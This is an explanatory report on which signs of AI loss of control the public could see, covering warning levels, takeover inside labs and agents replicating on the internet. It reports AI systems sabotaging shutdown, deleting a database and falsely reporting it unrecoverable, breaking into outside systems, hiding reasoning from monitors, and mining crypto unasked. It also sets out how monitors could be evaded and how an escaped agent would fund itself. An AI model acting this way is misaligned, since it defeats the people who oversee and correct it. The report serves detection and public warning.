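# Which signs of AI loss of control would be visible to ordinary citizens

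## What loss of control means and what the public can see

Loss of control is a state in which people can no longer steer or stop the AI systems they have built. Alan Turing, Norbert Wiener and I. J. Good, all founding figures of computing, worried about it long before anyone could build such a system. It became a practical concern with the arrival of agents, AI systems that carry out many steps on their own using tools such as a browser, a code editor or online accounts. California's Senate Bill 53, a 2025 law, counts loss of control among the safety incidents that AI developers should identify and report, and the European Union's code of practice for developers lists it as a systemic risk.

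Most of the evidence on whether AI systems remain under control is held inside companies, in logs, test results and models that nobody outside has used. How much the public can see depends on what "loss of control" means, and people use the term for very different things.

### A term with a wide range

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the research written by a large international group of experts, uses "loss of control" for scenarios in which AI systems "operate outside of anyone's control" and people could regain control only through extreme sacrifice, or not at all. Because the definition says "anyone's", it excludes a bank robbery by an AI system that a criminal directs. The criminal controls the system, so the robbery is misuse. The previous year's edition referred to "no clear path to regaining control"; the newer wording makes clear that regaining it might be possible.

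The EU code's definition of loss of control is broader. It covers "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", and is reproduced in full in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025). Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, use two small cases to show how much the two definitions differ. In one, a coding agent deleted a live database after its user had told it to change nothing. In the other, OpenAI's agent Operator bought something when the user had asked it only to find the cheapest offer. On a literal reading, both cases fall under the EU definition because the users could not "reliably direct" the systems. Neither comes close to meeting the Safety Report's definition, since both systems could be stopped without much trouble.

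The meaning of the term still varies. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*, uses wording close to the EU's, in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. The computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, apply the term to the break-ins of summer 2026, when AI agents under test reached and attacked real outside systems before people stopped them. A headline about "loss of control" may therefore refer to a wiped database or the end of human government. The narrow sense is more useful to citizens because it reserves the term for the outcome worth fearing, in which AI systems act outside anyone's control and regaining control is very hard or impossible. Milder and reversible cases can be called failures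 or incidents.

Experts disagree about how likely the narrow kind is. Some think AI will never have the necessary abilities, or that monitoring would catch it in time, while others consider even human extinction plausible. In February 2026 the Safety Report judged that AI systems showed early signs of the relevant abilities, but not at levels that would enable loss of control. By September the UN panel's co-chair, Yoshua Bengio, said that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had all been present together in a real system. However, the panel did not predict a severe loss of control.

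### Degrees of severity and levels of warning

Stix and colleagues tried to find out what researchers have in mind when they write about the subject. They read 130 works, found 40 loss-of-control scenarios in them, and could put a price on the outcome of only 12. They then placed those 12 on two scales: severity, which combines how many people an event harms and how badly, and persistence, which is the difficulty of interrupting the harm once it has begun. Money stands in for both. From the resulting picture they drew three bands:

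- **Deviation** covers events that cause some harm or inconvenience and that people can contain easily. The upper limit is a loss of about $1.4 billion, which is the US government's 2011 threshold for calling a cyberattack on data a national-level event, adjusted for inflation. The deleted database and the unwanted purchase belong here, and Stix and colleagues do not count them as loss of control at all.
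- **Bounded loss of control** covers great damage that people can contain in the end, perhaps at great cost. Eight of the 12 scenarios fall in this band. In one of them an AI system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure, hospitals and ports slow to a crawl, and people pull the machines offline while the system resists.
- **Strict loss of control** is as severe as possible and permanent. The remaining four scenarios are here, and all four end in human extinction.

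The bands are better for conveying scale than for measuring it. Both axes use the same dollar estimate, so the chart has no place for an event that does little damage at first but is almost impossible to stop. This matters a good deal for public warning, because a system that quietly spread across the internet might cost nobody much for months. The top band is also narrower in practice than it needs to be. According to *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), a loss that people can never reverse could leave them alive but completely marginalised. Stix and colleagues left the slow displacement of people by AI out of their study because they found it too uncertain to estimate in dollars.

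The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, has a scheme for sorting evidence, whereas Apollo's bands sort outcomes. The scheme, set out in *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), borrows a method from Cold War intelligence services, which listed what an enemy would have to do before an attack and then watched for it. An indicator is a behaviour that, in theory, would signal movement towards loss of control, and an indication is a documented case of that behaviour. For example, "AI systems avoid shutdown" is an indicator, and the matching indication is a Palisade Research experiment in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 trials.

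IST lists seven indicators: scheming, deception, manipulation of people, self-preservation, acquiring resources without permission, goal misgeneralisation and drift. Scheming is the covert pursuit of goals that developers or users did not intend. Goal misgeneralisation means that a system competently pursues a wrong goal that looked right during training. Drift is the slow decay of good behaviour after release. The warning level depends on how many indications have appeared and where.

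| Level | Name | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | No indications in research, testing or real use |
| 1 | Low | Indications only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Medium | Several studies converge on one indicator, or isolated incidents occur in real use |
| 3 | High | Incidents show a consistent pattern across different uses; two or more indicators appear together; the behaviour grows more frequent or sophisticated |
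| 4 | Severe | Widespread incidents; three or more indicators in a single case; strategic concealment; measurable harm |
| 5 | Emergency | Control mechanisms fail at their root, corrections do not work, and harm occurs at scale |

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues declined to say which level the world had reached. After the summer break-ins, their institute's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* put the incidents at Level 2, though it found five of the institute's seven indicators in them, including scheming and deception. This seems inconsistent with the table, which lists two indicators in one system among the marks of Level 3 and three in a single case among the marks of Level 4. The lower level is defensible, since the behaviours may have come from separate incidents and the agents were under test, not in ordinary commercial use. But the criteria leave room for argument, so a statement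 that the world is "at Level 2" gives citizens an expert judgement rather than a measurement. The level also depends on what has come to light, and it stays low if a system hides its conduct well or a company keeps quiet.

### Three pathways

A takeover is a loss of control in which AI systems deliberately seize power. Barrett and colleagues describe one school of thought that focuses on a powerful, misaligned system suddenly breaking out of a developer's laboratory. The laboratory is a natural starting point because, according to the Safety Report, leading companies have internal systems more capable than any they sell. The system would have to hide its goals from its testers, carry out a long plan, and then prevent the testers and others from taking countermeasures. Most of the public would have no contact with the system while it prepared.

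An AI system could also run on its own on the internet, outside the systems of the company or customer that started it. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) calls this a power-seeking agent, meaning one that escapes its original environment and gathers resources by itself. It would need computing power, access to a capable model and probably some means of payment, and it would have to get them through other people's networks and businesses. According to the paper, existing systems had not fully demonstrated the necessary abilities as of June 2026, but the gap was closing fast. An escape is a serious incident even if people can still find the system and switch it off, and it becomes loss of control when they can't, or can do so only with enormous expense or disruption.

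Gradual disempowerment is the loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces people in them. It does not require an AI to escape or plot, and Kulveit and colleagues argued in 2025 that even small, steady improvements in AI could cause it. The Safety Report calls the broader phenomenon "passive" loss of control, as opposed to "active" loss of control, in which a system undermines human control. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues similarly distinguish losing control *of* AI from losing control *to* it, and compare the second to Soviet citizens giving up property and free speech step by step to a party they had at first supported. According to *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026), people can lose control without any AI gaining it if the disruption is large enough.

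### Who the public is, and how signs reach it

An ordinary citizen here is anyone, expert or not, without access to the internal data of AI companies or governments. The group includes people who use chatbots, employees whose firms have brought in agents, independent security researchers, and volunteers who maintain free software and old websites. Kapoor and Narayanan mention an old wiki and a public software repository among the outside systems that OpenAI's agents used or attacked in 2026. People who maintain such systems can have evidence that the developer has missed.

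A public sign is anything such a person can observe, look up or be told that bears on whether control is being lost. People see some signs directly, such as the deleted database. The coding assistant wiped it during a freeze on changes, filled the gap with more than 4,000 invented user records, and wrongly claimed that nobody could restore the original. A customer with no access to the developer's logs could discover all of this, but could not tell whether the same thing was happening to many others.

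The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, built a Loss of Control Observatory using open-source intelligence, the systematic collection and analysis of publicly available information. Its researchers went through more than 183,000 chatbot conversations that users had posted publicly, and Bollinger and colleagues report that they found 698 credible incidents related to scheming in six months. A collection like this can reveal a pattern, but only among the conversations people chose to post.

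Other signs become public because those who hold the information disclose it. Much of what outsiders know about the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, comes from the two companies themselves. The UN panel's brief *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* relied on their disclosures and on an independent investigation by the research organisation METR. Disclosure can give the fullest picture, but the holder decides how much to release and when. Occasionally information gets out by accident. In March 2026 Anthropic left material about its unreleased model Claude Mythos Preview in an unsecured data store, and outsiders learned of the model and of the company's internal risk assessment weeks before any announcement.

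### Three tests for a public sign

A sign is useful as a public warning only if people without privileged access can observe it. Bollinger and colleagues interviewed 14 specialists, then rated 12 kinds of trace for how feasible they are to collect and how much they would contribute to detection. Only two scored high on both: conversations in which users catch an AI system defying or manipulating them, and outputs that go far beyond what the task required or are far more sophisticated than it called for. Outsiders cannot see several of the more informative traces, such as a company's records of its own model's activity. The ratings are informed opinion, since there was no confirmed case of loss of control to check them against. Access alone would not solve the problem, either. *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* (Verma, 2026) argues that the ability to detect loss of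 control has fallen behind what AI can do.

The sign must also point to loss of control rather than to something ordinary. The usual measure is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable an observation is if control is being lost than if it is not. Suppose a hospital's computers go down. Criminals and faulty updates cause such outages anyway, so an outage may be about as likely whether or not an AI system has escaped human control. The ratio is then near one, and the outage is almost no evidence of loss of control, even if it frightens patients. A ratio well above one should raise suspicion, and a ratio below one should lower it. The resulting level of suspicion also depends on how probable loss of control seemed beforehand, because fairly strong evidence for a very rare event can still leave that event improbable.

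Recognizing loss of control over an AI takes two steps. The first is attribution, which means establishing who or what caused an event. The second, which is easy to overlook, is establishing whether people can still stop the AI. In December 2025, a coding agent at Amazon's cloud business received a routine bug to fix, decided to delete and rebuild the whole production environment, and caused a 13-hour outage. A customer would have seen only the outage. Tracing it to an AI system would not have shown loss of control, because the company got its service back.

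Finally, the sign has to come before the point of no return, after which people can no longer stop or reverse the process. This is the hardest test to apply. Stix and colleagues warn that people may lose control so gradually that nobody can say when it happened, let alone predict it. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues include a threshold in their scheme beyond which people can restore safety only by destructive measures, but they note that the systems may already be in use at scale by Level 4, and that AI can act faster than people respond. A warning therefore has to leave enough time for the action needed, and passing a new law takes longer than ordering one server to be disconnected.

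Earlier signs of loss of control are harder for the public to see. Evidence at the bottom of IST's scale arises in laboratories, and the public learns of it only if the researchers publish. At the top, the harm is too large for anyone to overlook, but by then corrective measures have failed.

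## A takeover prepared inside an AI company

An AI system could behave well for as long as people are able to stop it, then change its conduct once they no longer can. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named this the treacherous turn in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. While a system whose goals conflict with those of its makers is weak, it has a reason to cooperate, because they can retrain it or switch it off. Once it is strong enough to win, that reason is gone, and it strikes without warning. In Bostrom's telling, clumsy early systems cause accidents, and the record improves as AI gets smarter. People reasonably conclude that smarter AI is safer, and the public evidence is most reassuring just before the turn.

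Cotra's *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* (2022) describes how such a takeover could develop. A fictional company, Magma, trains a model called Alex on many kinds of tasks and rewards it when human evaluators like the result. The evaluators make systematic mistakes, so Alex sometimes gets more reward by deceiving them than by being honest. Because Alex understands how its training works, it learns to look safe at all times, whatever its goals. Magma then uses many copies of Alex for scientific research and gradually loses track of what they are doing. At some point, seizing power becomes a better way for Alex to achieve its goals than pleasing people. Cotra assumes that companies race ahead, that this kind of training keeps producing stronger models, and that the companies take only basic precautions. She considers the exact story very unlikely but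 uses it to make the argument easier to follow.

The scenario *AI 2027*, which the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, is more useful on what outsiders would see, because it covers the news as well as the laboratory. Its fictional company, OpenBrain, keeps its best model to itself from early 2027 and later sells a smaller, cheaper version. By September the internal model, Agent-4, does most of the company's AI research and has goals of its own. OpenBrain's safety staff find signs of these goals, and the public first learns that Agent-4 exists in October, when a whistleblower passes the staff's memo to the *New York Times*. In one of the two endings, the company keeps using Agent-4, which builds a successor loyal to itself. AI systems win people's trust over the next few years, then kill almost everyone in 2030.

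The scenario's predictions have a mixed record so far. Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own work in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) and found that the measurable quantities had moved at roughly 65% of the predicted pace, which they later raised to about 75%. By November, however, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that AI was already speeding up AI research by the amount predicted for five months later.

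### What each step would show

The pathway begins with a model that passes its tests. Outsiders can see the results if the company publishes them, but they can't tell from the results whether the model is well-behaved or just able to look that way. In its April 2026 risk report, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos Preview appeared to be the best-aligned model it had released, though the model sometimes took concerning actions. A company could reach a finding like that because its model had really improved, or because the model only appeared aligned, as in the early part of Bostrom's story.

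The company may then use the model internally long before releasing it, or without ever planning to release it. According to *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025), Anthropic appears to have used Opus 4.6 and 4.7 internally before releasing them, and OpenAI appears to have done the same with GPT-5.5. Outsiders usually learn of this later, from the company itself. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed an unreleased "Model 2", which its staff used heavily for coding, agent work and generating data, Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Governments can learn just as late. The policy analyst Dave Kasten, whom Hashim quotes in *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, pointed out that Anthropic was using Mythos internally about a month before the US government knew of it.

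The model then helps to build its successors. The public may see much of this step, since faster research leads to faster releases and to results that companies like to show off. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that a mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem open for more than 150 years, and that an unreleased OpenAI model helped to generate a large batch of other proofs. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. But outsiders have no way to check whether a model is also passing its own preferences on to the next one, and the company's staff may not be able to tell either.

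An AI model gains access and trust gradually, as staff let it approve code that people used to review, give it passwords, leave it running for longer, and perhaps ask it to monitor other models. Each decision has a sound business reason, and most are never made public. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* gives the best outside view of this step so far. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave the assessors access to their most capable internal models and private information about how they used and monitored them. METR assessed whether agents could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents of early 2026 could plausibly start a small one but could not make it very robust, and it expected that to change substantially within months. Even this assessment depended on the companies' goodwill, since any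 of them could have withdrawn silently before approving the release of its information.

Open action is the only step that everybody would see. If the treacherous turn argument is right, the system would act openly when it expects that people won't be able to respond.

### The gap between internal and public models

People learn what AI can do, and how it misbehaves, largely from the models they can use. That knowledge is out of date if a company's internal model is much stronger than the one it sells. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) notes that companies often fix problems the public finds in released products, and that purely internal use removes this pressure. Internal models also shape later products, so a hidden fault can spread to all of them. The longer a company keeps a stronger model internal, the longer that model could prepare a takeover using abilities that nobody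 outside has had a chance to test.

Companies have good reasons to keep a gap between their internal and public models. A private model speeds up its owner's work without helping rivals, while selling it lets competitors train cheaper models on its outputs, a practice known as distillation. Of the 20 researchers who gave a clear answer in interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half expected companies to keep models capable of AI research internal, and only a fifth expected a public release. One interviewee expected companies to distill their own models and sell only the cheaper result, much as OpenBrain does.

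The researchers also named pressures in the other direction, including the need for revenue, leaks, and the industry's habit of boasting. The forecasting group FutureSearch doubted *AI 2027* partly because of the need for revenue, since the story requires a leading company to spend most of its resources on AI for its own use. Customers would probably notice this through higher prices, tighter usage limits or products that stopped improving.

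Kokotajlo guessed in a 2025 post that the gap between unreleased and public models was about three to nine months. There is plenty of testimony for late 2026, but no comparable figure. Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI, and they said both companies have unreleased models "far more powerful" than their public ones, which could mean a gap of three months or a year.

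The most precise numbers concern Model 2, but they imply leads of different sizes. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), a review of the company's August report, Zvi Mowshowitz notes that Model 2 was 1.5 points ahead on Anthropic's general index of capabilities, or about one month of progress. On a test of how well models could substitute for Anthropic's own researchers, it scored 62.8%, against 50.3% for Mythos 5, then the company's top model. That gap looks like much more than a month of progress, but the older Mythos Preview had scored 54.8%, so scores on this test do not rise steadily from one model to the next. Mowshowitz suspects that the index understates Model 2 because Anthropic did not try to give an internal tool every general skill.

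Anthropic reported that its most concrete tests no longer registered increases in capability, and that it had less confidence in its assessment of Model 2 than in earlier assessments. It also told Axios that Model 2 was one of many exploratory versions it never meant to release. If so, unreleased models are routine, and only their size and use are informative.

A gap of a given length also matters more than it did in 2025. If a company really is progressing twice as fast as before, a six-month gap contains what used to be a year of progress. To let outsiders follow this, Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026) propose in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that developers disclose their internal models' capabilities, how they use the models, what safeguards they apply and who oversees them.

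### Indirect signs and their ordinary causes

Outsiders can watch an AI company even if they cannot see its models. But a takeover prepared inside the company would happen during very fast progress, which by itself produces nearly all the same signs.

Delayed releases are the best documented of these signs, but the known cases have other explanations. OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model in summer 2026 because it could not rule out critical hacking abilities. Two of its staff told a security conference that the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security", according to MINT Research's *AI Security and Loss of Control* (2026). Anthropic has delayed training a recent model for security reasons. These delays suggest that the models are dangerous, but they may be evidence against a takeover. A company that can hold back its own model is still making decisions, and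 nobody would have a reason to delay a scheming model that had fooled everyone.

Data centres are hard to build in secret because they need land, permits, cooling and grid connections. Neighbours, local officials and anyone who buys satellite images can follow the work and learn how much computing power a company will have, but not who or what directs it. A company would order the same buildings whether it had many customers or its model had secretly taken control of its planning. Power demand far beyond what the company's sales and training could account for would be more unusual, but outsiders seldom have the figures to work that out. A system that took over existing data centres would not need to build anything.

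Staff departures are more informative if the people who leave give up a lot of money and state a specific reason. Usually they don't, and people also leave because of rival offers, exhaustion or ordinary disagreements. Several employees told Mills that executives had lost touch with the severity of the risks, but people could leave over that complaint even if the company's models were entirely under control. Departures also can't reveal problems that employees haven't noticed.

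Sudden secrecy is weak evidence of a takeover, because companies also go quiet to protect trade secrets, to keep spies out, or because their lawyers tell them to. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain restricts knowledge of its best model well before the model turns against it. If a company abruptly stopped publishing risk reports it had promised, the public would have reason to ask why. But an absence may reveal little. The terms of the METR exercise, for example, allowed a company to drop out for any reason without the public ever hearing of it.

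A rough calculation shows how weak such evidence is. Suppose that several senior safety researchers leave a company in one quarter, and that this has a 30% chance of happening in an ordinary race and a 45% chance if a takeover is under way. These figures are invented, but they err toward overstating the strength of the sign. The likelihood ratio is 1.5, so someone who had put the chance of a takeover at 1% should now put it at about 1.5%. Four independent signs of the same strength would raise it to about 5%. But these signs are not independent, because a single breakthrough could lead a company to delay a release, tighten secrecy, order more power and frighten some of its staff, all in the same month. The four together are therefore only slightly stronger evidence than one.

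Stronger signs would involve a failed attempt to control the AI. A company might announce that it had shut a model down while customers or other firms could still see it operating, or executives might be unable to explain who had approved a large purchase. These signs would appear late, and incompetence also causes them, but ordinary progress rarely does.

### Whether early attempts would give the game away

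Those who expect no warning argue that a system clever enough to take over would wait until it expected to win. It could work out that a failed attempt might lose it everything, because people would delete or retrain it, while waiting would carry little risk and bring more access and more capable successors. Cotra adds that catching an attempt might make matters worse. The easiest response would be to penalise the model in training, which she expects would tend to make it more patient and calculating, leaving researchers with fewer warning signs.

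The reply is that capability arrives in stages. Some systems will be able to attempt a takeover before any can succeed, and some of those will misjudge their chances. A model may also have a reason to hurry, because its company will replace it within months, perhaps with a model that has different goals. METR found agents at roughly this intermediate stage. They could plausibly start a rogue deployment but could not defend it well.

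Anthropic's August report contains a related argument, which Mowshowitz summarises: to succeed even once, a model would have to think about its plan so much that monitors would catch it at least once. This argument is strong if each piece of plotting gives the monitor an independent chance of discovery. If a monitor has only a 1% chance of catching any single piece, and the plan takes 500 of them, the chance that it misses every one is 0.99^500, or about 0.7%. But if the model can plot in a way that the monitor can't read at all, the monitor will miss all 500.

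This worry is plausible. Mills's sources described advanced internal models that hid their reasoning entirely or wrote a cover story for the people monitoring them. In its August report, Anthropic said its current models were unlikely to have strong covert abilities, but acknowledged that it might be wrong. Mowshowitz thinks this is probably true for now but will become less true. He also doubts that monitors would recognise a serious plot among the lesser misconduct that companies already detect and tolerate. To show what a company can miss, he cites 141,006 test runs in which Anthropic's models had internet access they were not supposed to have. The company found out only when events at OpenAI prompted it to go back and look.

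Anyone who expects no warning signs must assume that the first system with a lasting desire for power also judges its own chances well, can hide its reasoning, and can rely on all its copies to wait. Less capable systems with similar goals must also wait, or be so few that people never encounter them. Anyone who expects visible failures must assume that bad goals appear in weaker systems, that those systems act on them, and that someone recognises the result as an attempt to gain power rather than a bug. The public would then find out only if the company disclosed the incident or failed to keep it secret.

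Some AI agents seem fairly likely to attempt a takeover before they can succeed, since only a few out of an enormous number would need to judge badly. Citizens are less likely to see these attempts and understand them, especially if fast progress shortens the time between the first system that can try and the first that can win. If reports of such attempts became common and then stopped, outsiders would not know whether the companies had solved the problem or had trained their models to wait for a better chance.

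### The physical stage

An AI that had gained control inside the company would still have to deal with several billion people outside it. *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, published in 2025 by the American research organisation RAND, examines the most extreme version of this stage, human extinction. Its lead author, Michael Vermeer, summarised the work in the Scientific American article *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* His team started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They examined three methods, asking only whether an AI could cause extinction and leaving aside whether it would try.

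They concluded that an AI probably could not kill everyone with nuclear weapons. Even if it launched all of the more than 12,000 warheads held by nine countries, some people would most likely survive the blasts, the fallout and the nuclear winter. The AI would prepare by breaking into military systems or deceiving the people with authority to launch. Armed forces and intelligence services might notice, but they would be unlikely to tell anyone. Citizens might see a flood of false reports during an international crisis, but human propagandists would produce the same kind of reports.

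Pathogens worried the team more. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, but Vermeer's team thought a combination of pathogens could probably be almost 100% lethal. The AI would still have to reach communities that cut themselves off. Someone would have to make the pathogens, so laboratory workers and suppliers of specialised materials would have the best chance of noticing anything beforehand. The public would have almost no chance of noticing until people fell ill, and at first the outbreak could look natural.

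The geoengineering route would be the hardest to hide. The RAND team found that ordinary global warming would not cause extinction, but that a few hundred million tonnes of much more powerful greenhouse gases could make the whole planet uninhabitable. That is less than the mass of plastic people make in a year, but producing it would still take an enormous industry, with factories, raw materials, workers and neighbours. The gases would also be detectable in the air. In 2018 atmospheric scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned gas, had unexpectedly risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, and later work traced much of the rise to eastern China. RAND's quantity is more than ten thousand times that annual rise. However, CFC-11 emissions had been rising for several years before the scientists reported them, and there were functioning governments to receive the report.

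Vermeer lists four things an AI would need for any of these plans: the aim of causing extinction, control of the relevant physical systems, the ability to persuade people to help and keep quiet, and the ability to keep running without people to maintain it. The aim can't be seen, but human helpers might warn others. The last requirement would be the easiest to notice, because power stations, chip factories and repairs would have to run without human workers. Still, people might see these preparations without being alarmed, as in the worse ending of *AI 2027*, where governments approve the robot factories and people welcome the wealth they bring.

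Critics replied that RAND had used the wrong threshold, since an AI could take control without killing everyone. Conquerors usually need to kill only a small part of a population. The Netherlands, a country of roughly nine million, surrendered in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people. Once an AI held power this way, it could take as long as it liked over anything else. The critics also saw no reason why an AI smarter than RAND's analysts would limit itself to the three methods those analysts had considered. They argued that it could pay people to do physical work, or trick them into it, instead of waiting for capable robots.

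The first objection is more a reason not to take comfort from RAND's result than a refutation of it, because the team deliberately considered only extinction. The objection is important for public warning because a seizure of power by threats, bribery and a limited show of force would need few of the preparations that are hard to hide. The factories and the gases, if they came at all, could come when atmospheric scientists might still detect them but nobody could shut them down.

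## Traces left by an AI system running on its own on the internet

An AI system running on its own on the internet would depend on other people's computers and services, so it would leave traces with cloud companies, payment firms and website owners. Sometimes a customer would also get a bill they can't explain.

In July 2023, METR called this danger "autonomous replication and adaptation". *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) summarises the threat model as an agent earning money through freelance work or cybercrime, spending it on computing power, and using that power to run more copies of itself. The agent does not have to steal its own model from the developer. METR returned to the subject in 2024, calling it "rogue replication", and *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) cites that work for the central worry that replication would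 let AI systems operate beyond human control.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines rogue replication as one or a few agents becoming able to copy themselves, secure computing power and evade shutdown. The resulting population outlives its original task and runs without anyone's permission. An organisation can cap how much its own agents spend and how many run, but nobody has the authority to shut down all the copies once they escape. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) distinguishes copying that a person deliberately starts from copying that an agent starts on its own initiative, though victims could rarely tell which had happened.

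Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, runs a set of self-replication tasks called RepliBench. Success rates on its self-replication tests rose from under 5% to over 60% in two years, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that the five best models of late summer 2025 were good at obtaining computing power and money but struggled to copy themselves onto new machines and keep their access. AISI thought the models would probably fail to replicate in real conditions, and it had no evidence of any model trying to do so spontaneously.

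Those results are more than a year old. In October 2026, *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) listed break-ins and breakouts by AI agents as having happened and full escape as still hypothetical. A month earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had warned that a swarm of agents might be able to take over the internet within six to 12 months (Ortutay, 2026, *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios*). Sceptics replied that the summer's "rogue" agents had been working towards goals that people had set. They may well be right about the agents' motives, but the traces would be much the same, because an agent that copies itself to finish somebody's task needs the same computers and money as one pursuing its own goals.

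### What the system needs and who would notice

The plainest trace is the bill for computing power, which the account holder sees. The cloud company also knows which account rents which machines. If the system runs on machines without their owners' permission, the owners may notice slow computers or processors that are busy at odd times. One specialist interviewed by Bollinger and colleagues expected that an agent that broke into a server would probably fix the security hole it had used, to keep other intruders out. Bollinger and colleagues wrongly call this a signature with no direct parallel among human attackers. In 2020 somebody broke into Citrix network devices around the world, removed rival malware and blocked further attacks through the same hole. A website owner who finds an unexplained fix is therefore more likely to have had a human intruder than an AI.

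The system also needs a model to run on. If it rents access to one, the company running the model has a record of the requests. If it runs a stolen copy, the developer is best placed to notice the theft. Anyone can download an openly available model, and the download reveals almost nothing about how the model will be used.

Money matters because the system has to keep paying. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) puts the condition for self-funding as a simple inequality:

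E[R] ≥ C_inf + C_tool + C_cloud + C_tx + C_retry

The left side is the revenue the agent can expect over some period. The right side adds up the costs of running the model, using paid tools, renting servers, making transactions and repeating failed work. Bollinger and colleagues estimate that a very active agent might produce 5 million tokens (short chunks of text) a day, at a cost of about $75. That is roughly $27,000 a year just to run the model, an amount a small business can spend without anyone outside noticing. A thousand such agents would cost $27 million a year and be much harder to overlook, so the financial trace is faintest when the system is small and easiest to stop.

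Usually, only banks, payment firms and customers would see an AI system earning money. Cryptocurrency is an exception because anyone can inspect many of its ledgers. But a ledger lists addresses and amounts without showing whether a person or a program controls an address, and one of the study's interviewees warned that analysts tend to read too much into such records. An AI agent can leave this kind of trace. An experimental agent called ROME mined cryptocurrency during training without instructions to do so, according to BeInCrypto's *AI Agent Went Off-Script, Set Up a Hidden Tunnel, and Mined Crypto* (2026).

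An AI system's accounts tie it to companies that could cut it off. *Self-Sovereign Agent* points out that even an agent with plenty of money depends on a particular host or on an account whose provider checks identities. The provider holds the sign-up details and payment records, while the public sees at most a profile and some posts. Fake profiles are a realistic possibility, since Fortune (2026) reported that British testers found agents had created some during tests. Investigators now treat a person with no online history as suspicious, though someone who values privacy may also have none.

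Copies that work together have to communicate, and sometimes they do so openly. OpenAI disclosed, for example, that its agents had used a public wiki as a shared message board. More often, each computer's owner would see only a fragment of the activity. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026) found less research on this problem than on any of the other four kinds of attack it reviewed. Nobody has yet established which methods would catch a coordinated group of agents, or how many false alarms those methods would raise.

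### Twelve traces and their ratings

The fullest attempt to rank such traces is a June 2026 study by Bollinger and colleagues from the AI Governance Taskforce at Arcadia Impact. They spent twelve weeks on it alongside other jobs. They reviewed writing on open-source investigation, cyber threat intelligence, AI safety and technology governance, then held 14 interviews under the Chatham House Rule, which lets researchers use what people say without naming them. The interviewees included security engineers, people who deploy advanced models, and investigators of weapons programmes and human rights abuses.

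The team built two threat models from this material, using a cybersecurity framework that describes an attacker by its identity, capabilities, infrastructure and victims. One model is of a power-seeking agent. The other is of an agent with legitimate access inside an institution, which the team considers the nearer danger. In the team's escape scenario, an agent copies itself from a laboratory to outside servers over several weeks. It later pays for more computing with cryptocurrency, and its first funds come from rewards for reporting software bugs. By the time the laboratory's researchers notice unusual use of their computers, several outside copies are already running, and nobody outside the laboratory has noticed anything.

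The table gives the team's ratings for seven of its 12 traces. The last column is an inference from the study's descriptions, not one of its ratings.

| Trace | Feasibility | Value | Who would see it first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output far more thorough or sophisticated than the task called for | High | High | Users and victims |
| Network traffic to companies that run large models | Medium | High | Those companies and network operators |
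| Unexpected outside connections, or copying across servers | Low; high with regulatory access | High | Cloud companies |
| Activity in public code repositories, including leaked passwords | High | Medium | Anyone who looks |
| Reports in AI incident databases | High | Medium | Anyone who looks |
| Recurring quirks in how agents set up websites and servers | Medium | Medium | Specialists with public records |
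| Non-stop activity at an inhuman pace | Medium | Low | Anyone following the account |

The sign in the top row makes sense because human attackers have limited time and do the minimum. It is odd for an intruder to use the skill of a state intelligence service on a trivial target. A person falsifying accounts would change a few numbers, while an AI might rewrite the whole database. All three specialists interviewed about behaviour thought this the most reliable sign. But it mainly shows that an AI did the work, and an AI directed by a criminal can be just as thorough as one acting on its own. The specialists also said that human and AI attacks were becoming harder to tell apart. Security teams don't usually record whether an attack involved AI, so there is little data to test the idea.

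In their table, Bollinger and colleagues rate the search for unexpected connections low on feasibility unless regulators open up the data. This is harder to reconcile with the rest of the study, where they list the search among their three priorities and say it needs no help from AI companies or security services. Public records of website names and security certificates can show that a new server exists, but they seldom show what is running on it.

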